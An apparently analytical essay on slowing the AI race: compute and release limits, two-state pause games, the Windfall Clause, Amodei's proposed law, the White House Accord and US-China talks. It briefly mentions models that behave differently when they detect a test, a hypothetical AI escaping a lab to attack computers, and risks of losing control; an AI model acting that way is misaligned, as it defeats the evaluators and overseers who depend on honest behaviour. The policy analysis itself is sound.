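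In December 2026 ChinaTalk argued that this is too pessimistic, because part of China's speed comes from copying American models. It compared two kinds of slowdown. One would limit what companies can use to develop AI, such as computing power or AI help with research. The other would let companies develop models as before but make them wait longer to release them.

#### Limits on computing power and methods

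According to ChinaTalk, limits of this kind would take away a good part of America's lead but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up half its computing power loses less than half its progress.

IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a lead of about 13 months. At that rate, an eightfold advantage would give a little under 10 months and a fourfold advantage about 6.5 months. Chinese companies can shorten the lead by copying, and IFP estimates that they recover 6.5 months this way today.

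| American advantage in computing power | Lead without copying | Lead if copying always recovers 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8-fold | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 4-fold | 6.5 months | none | 3.3 months |

The last column is probably closer to the truth, because a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. So if IFP's rate is right, America could give up half its computing power and keep most of its lead.

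A limit on using AI for research is harder to assess. If it halved the speed of American progress while Chinese companies continued at full speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. If having less to copy also slowed the Chinese companies to three quarters of their present speed, the lead would last 28 months. They would slow down more if they depend heavily on copying, and less if they start to automate their own research. America would have to know which was happening in time to change course.

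#### Delayed releases

If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true gap, including private models, to stay about the same or even grow. But Chinese companies could still learn from models that were already out, so for a while their new releases might nearly match the best American models on sale to the public. Some customers might switch, although ChinaTalk doubts that all the revenue American companies lost would go to Chinese ones.

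Delaying releases gives companies time to test their models and prepare for misuse, but it doesn't slow AI development itself. METR linked Anthropic's acceleration to models that the company had not released. A rule about releases would still let Anthropic use those models to build their successors, and much of the danger of losing control would come from that use. ChinaTalk suggests combining the two approaches, partly for this reason.

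#### How much is there to copy?

ChinaTalk's argument depends on its estimate of how much copying helps China, and there is little evidence for that estimate. IFP based its figure partly on a few experiments that DeepSeek published. If copying saves Chinese companies only two or three months, holding back releases would slow them only a little, and a slowdown in America would shrink the American lead more.

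Defences against copying also complicate the estimate. OpenAI says its testers used to recover a model's hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in less than 1 percent. If such defences work, they already prevent much of the copying by Chinese companies that a delayed release would prevent. That alone should widen America's lead and leave more room for a slowdown. But resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

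Spies can steal a model before its release, and keeping it private for longer gives them more time to do so. Better protection against theft, one of Anthropic's reasons for its six-week delay, therefore also affects how much of its lead America could safely give up.

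## Which agreements make it matter less who is first?

A developer that slows down alone gives up part of its lead. An agreement can avoid this by changing the conditions of the race for every developer. It might slow them all down, reduce their number, make losing less harmful, or require them all to take the same precautions.

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues covers mergers, sharing the prize, and safety laws. In it, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose a safety level of μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. Mergers lower n and sharing the prize lowers e, so both raise the safety level. A safety law sets that level directly. The formula doesn't include a speed limit, but in Gan's comparison a common rule on speed reduced the danger far more than one lab's restraint did.

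Sharing the prize makes a rival's safe win easier to accept, while a safety law makes a careless project's win less dangerous.

### When would two states pause?

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that no state would keep to it, because each would gain by racing while others paused. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues test this with a game between two states. Each state either pauses, which means taking every precaution, or races. The researchers assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins.

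The game has four other inputs. The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C measures how bad it would be to lose control of the AI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It has no upper limit, so a catastrophe can be far worse than losing to a rival. The last input, σ, is technological uncertainty.

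If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 on its rival. If the states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, a state that races alone wins 82 percent of the time.

There are four possible results. If C is high enough, both states pause whatever the other does, and if it is low enough, both race. At values in between, closely matched states pause only if each trusts the other to pause too. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the follower races to try to overtake it.

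Here are one state's payoffs for equal capabilities, W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| What the two states do | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races, the other pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 |
| This state pauses, the other races | 0.06 | −0.43 |

With C = 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a coordination game when C rises above 1.6. With C = 5, a state does better by pausing if it thinks its rival is more than 20 percent likely to pause too. When C is above 8.9, a state pauses even if it knows that its rival is racing.

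A lead changes these thresholds. If one state is ahead by 0.2, a little more than the gain from racing, both race when C is below 1.4, only the follower races when C is between 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause, even without trust, when C is above 3.6.

The thresholds also depend heavily on the other inputs. The table returns to equally capable states and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
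|---|---|---|
| Original case | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk, with the same gain in speed | C above 6.8 | C above 32 |
| Pausing still leaves a 5% risk | C above 2.7 | C above 13.8 |

The 15 percent figure is a compromise between surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, while an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. Neither figure measures how much danger racing adds. A government that thought racing carried only a 5 percent risk would need to fear a catastrophe much more before it agreed to pause than one that thought the risk was 15 percent.

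The meaning of σ is also unclear. In the formulas, it measures how much luck decides who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins.

A state that pauses can therefore still win. In the original case, it beats a racing rival 18 percent of the time, and when it wins, its AI is perfectly safe. If pausing meant dropping out, and the rival raced regardless, the risk of catastrophe would be 15 percent whether or not this state paused. Racing would then always be the better choice, however large C was, for the same reason as in Tan's model. So the game is a better argument for slow, careful development than for a ban by one country.

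What governments do depends on how large they think C is. Roussel and colleagues believe governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in autumn 2023 and President Biden's order on AI safety from the same autumn, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### A promise to stop and assist

OpenAI made the best-known promise to leave a race. In its 2018 charter, it warned that late-stage AGI development could become a competition without time for adequate precautions. If a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

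Such a promise could make a close race much safer. In the version of the 2013 model where all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its advantage over the next team. Suppose enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team and 0.7 ahead of the third. If the second team drops out, the leader can raise its safety from 20 to 70 percent and still win.

The main difficulty is that OpenAI itself decides whether a rival deserves its help. Its founders deeply distrusted the head of DeepMind, so they would probably not have stopped competing with DeepMind. The trigger is also ambiguous, because two companies can each have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. If OpenAI chose badly, it would give its staff and knowledge to a project that might misuse them, and that project would have one fewer rival to stop it.

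In September 2026 OpenAI was still competing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it launching many new products and reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors at that valuation expect OpenAI to profit from its own work, and would have reason to resist if it stopped competing and helped Anthropic. Yet the two-year condition may be close to being met, because leaders at both companies expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, although that isn't quite the same as building AGI.

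### Joint projects

Companies or countries could also merge their projects before anyone is close to finishing, and merging them all into one would end the race. In the 2013 model, when teams have no information about capabilities and both μ and e equal 1, going from three teams to two raises safety from 33 to 50 percent.

The most ambitious agreement would create a single project for the whole world. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium called MAGIC, which would be the only body allowed to build advanced AI. Its member states would share the benefits and enforce a ban on anyone else building it.

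Merging rival projects into one would concentrate power. If a few people took control of the only project, nobody else would have an AI strong enough to resist them. A single project might also settle on a single design, leaving no alternative if that design had a hidden fault. The members would still disagree about what the AI should do, so some of the rivalry would continue inside the project. A merger of American companies alone might alarm China.

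The parties may also disagree about who should give up their advantage first. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. A leader in AI would likewise want to keep its lead until it was sure the others were complying, and the followers would have to stop their own work while still behind.

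### The Windfall Clause

Under a Windfall Clause, companies promise in advance to donate a large share of any extremely large profits they make from AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits more fairly. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely gives up little by signing.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the promise to the 2013 model. The winner donates a share τ of the prize. Winners and losers both get some satisfaction from the donations, but they may value donated money less than their own profits. If they value it at 1 − d of what they would value the same profit, the clause multiplies the enmity between them by

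(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

The gap between winning and losing shrinks, so companies have less reason to cut corners. The table shows the results for two teams with public capabilities, μ = 1 and e = 1.

| Share of the prize donated | Value of a donated dollar to the companies | Chance of disaster | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 80 cents | 45% | 0.36 |
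| 90% | 80 cents | 12% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 20 cents | 60% | 0.14 |
| 50% | Nothing | 67% | 0.08 |

The choice of causes matters as much as the size of the donation. The clause makes the race safer and leaves companies better off when they care about the causes they would fund. If they don't care at all, they have no reason to sign, because the clause makes the prize smaller without making the race safer.

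A profit-sharing clause could be written to take effect only once every competitor had signed, so that nobody gave up profits while a rival kept everything. But any one competitor could then block it by refusing to sign, and a state that wants military power may not care about a promise to share profits.

A company might also want to withdraw after learning that it was ahead. In the 50 percent example with donated dollars worth 80 cents, the leader still prefers the clause unless it could win without it while taking more than 90 percent of all precautions. The greater worry, which O'Keefe and colleagues recognised, is that after the race the winner may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts that are supposed to make it pay.

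### Publishing everything

In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish every capability finding slow down to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because no lab can get ahead. In the 2013 model, by contrast, evenly matched teams with public capabilities take no precautions at all, because they can still win by skipping them. Publication removes the reason to hurry only if it continues until the end of the race. If companies shared their methods once and then went back to working in secret, they would be more evenly matched and might race even harder.

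Publication also helps careless developers as much as careful ones, and it helps those who don't publish most of all, because a company that reads everyone else's findings and hides its own would soon be in front. The American companies would also be giving China much more than it can now get by copying their models' answers.

### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei's proposals, which have become stricter during 2026, come closest to a common rule for the leading companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic published in June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over 500 million dollars from AI or spend over a billion dollars a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents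 within 15 days. A government agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model, but the framework would not directly limit how fast companies develop AI.

In September Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and speed limits. He noted that some of this coordination raises legal difficulties and needs government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger.

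In November he outlined a law with five elements. The details appear in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and the government or testers it licensed would examine the models. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The last two elements concern speed:

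- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- The government could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until their safety had improved enough. Amodei doesn't say what those levels should be.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. The capability thresholds fit this definition best. The waiting period affects that timing only indirectly.

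Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter than the one it wants in law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait badly inadequate and supposes that six more model generations might be enough to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. These totals are probably too high, given Gould and Bostock's estimate of 126 days for a 60-day wait.

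OpenAI has accepted part of this programme. It followed Anthropic in promising access to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei's plan is more detailed and has more explicit limits than anything OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI has proposed.

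### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The head of Microsoft attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

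The one-page accord calls for four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. The companies are also supposed to make sure their models don't break into other systems.

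Nothing in the accord limits how fast a company develops AI. It isn't legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass with very different standards. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of making them law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

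### The American–Chinese talks

In September Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American summary, which also promises a channel for reporting AI incidents. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, pointed out that the White House gave no starting date and didn't say which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

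Before the next meeting, in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (Head Topics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). After the meeting, he reported that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this will work.

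The talks don't limit speed either. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump saying America is "not going to be putting on brakes" because it leads China by a lot. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent treats the military understanding as separate from the competition and describes tighter limits on China's access to chips. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump's promise of "joint guardrails" and notes that he repeated his "whoever wins" slogan at the same press conference.

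The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning might stop China from treating the attack as an act of war. But the channel wouldn't show either country whether the other was slowing down, which is what states in a coordination game most need to know.

| Arrangement | Limits speed? | Requires checks? | Who could verify it | Who could enforce it |
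|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | Yes | Yes | Embedded evaluators and government testers | The government, if the law passes |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slightly | No | Evaluators, if they have enough access | Only Anthropic |
| White House Accord | No | Yes | Each company's outside auditor | Only the companies themselves |
| American–Chinese incident channel | No | No | Each side relies on the other's reports | Nobody |
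| Human control of military AI | No | Human involvement in decisions | No published method | Nobody |

A limit on computing power would be easier to verify than a capability threshold, because outsiders can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use. Testers need access to the model to check a capability threshold, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Capability thresholds may work in a domestic law with evaluators inside each company, but America and China are unlikely to admit each other's evaluators to their best laboratories.

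### Who would benefit from the rules?

The most common objection to Amodei's plan is regulatory capture, where companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can afford compliance and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can. A rule that slowed everyone equally would also keep the companies in their current order, with Anthropic in front.

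Some features of the plan count against this reading. It would exempt smaller companies, although a growing challenger would have to comply just as it became a serious rival. The waiting period would probably set the leader back most, since followers could use the time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to ask for either.

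Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) charges more specifically that the outside evaluators belong to a movement tied to Anthropic by money, friendship and marriage. Its claim that Anthropic and its associates control all the evaluators goes too far, and is hard to reconcile with, for example, METR's public statement about Anthropic's redactions. But people who share a company's outlook may honestly miss its mistakes, so a government that licensed evaluators would need rules on conflicts of interest.

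Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that the checks would be effective. He can't see how to write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another for its own use.

Opponents of an international agreement, such as The Blaze, worry that foreign governments could use shared AI rules to restrict what Americans may say. Negotiators could reduce that danger by limiting the agreement to the training and testing of the most powerful models.

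Other critics think slowing down isn't enough. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. If every country obeyed such a ban, nobody would need to ask who would be first. But an American ban would take America out of the race without binding China. In the game by Roussel and colleagues, a self-interested state would withdraw only if that made the other state more careful, so the case for the ban depends partly on whether China would follow.
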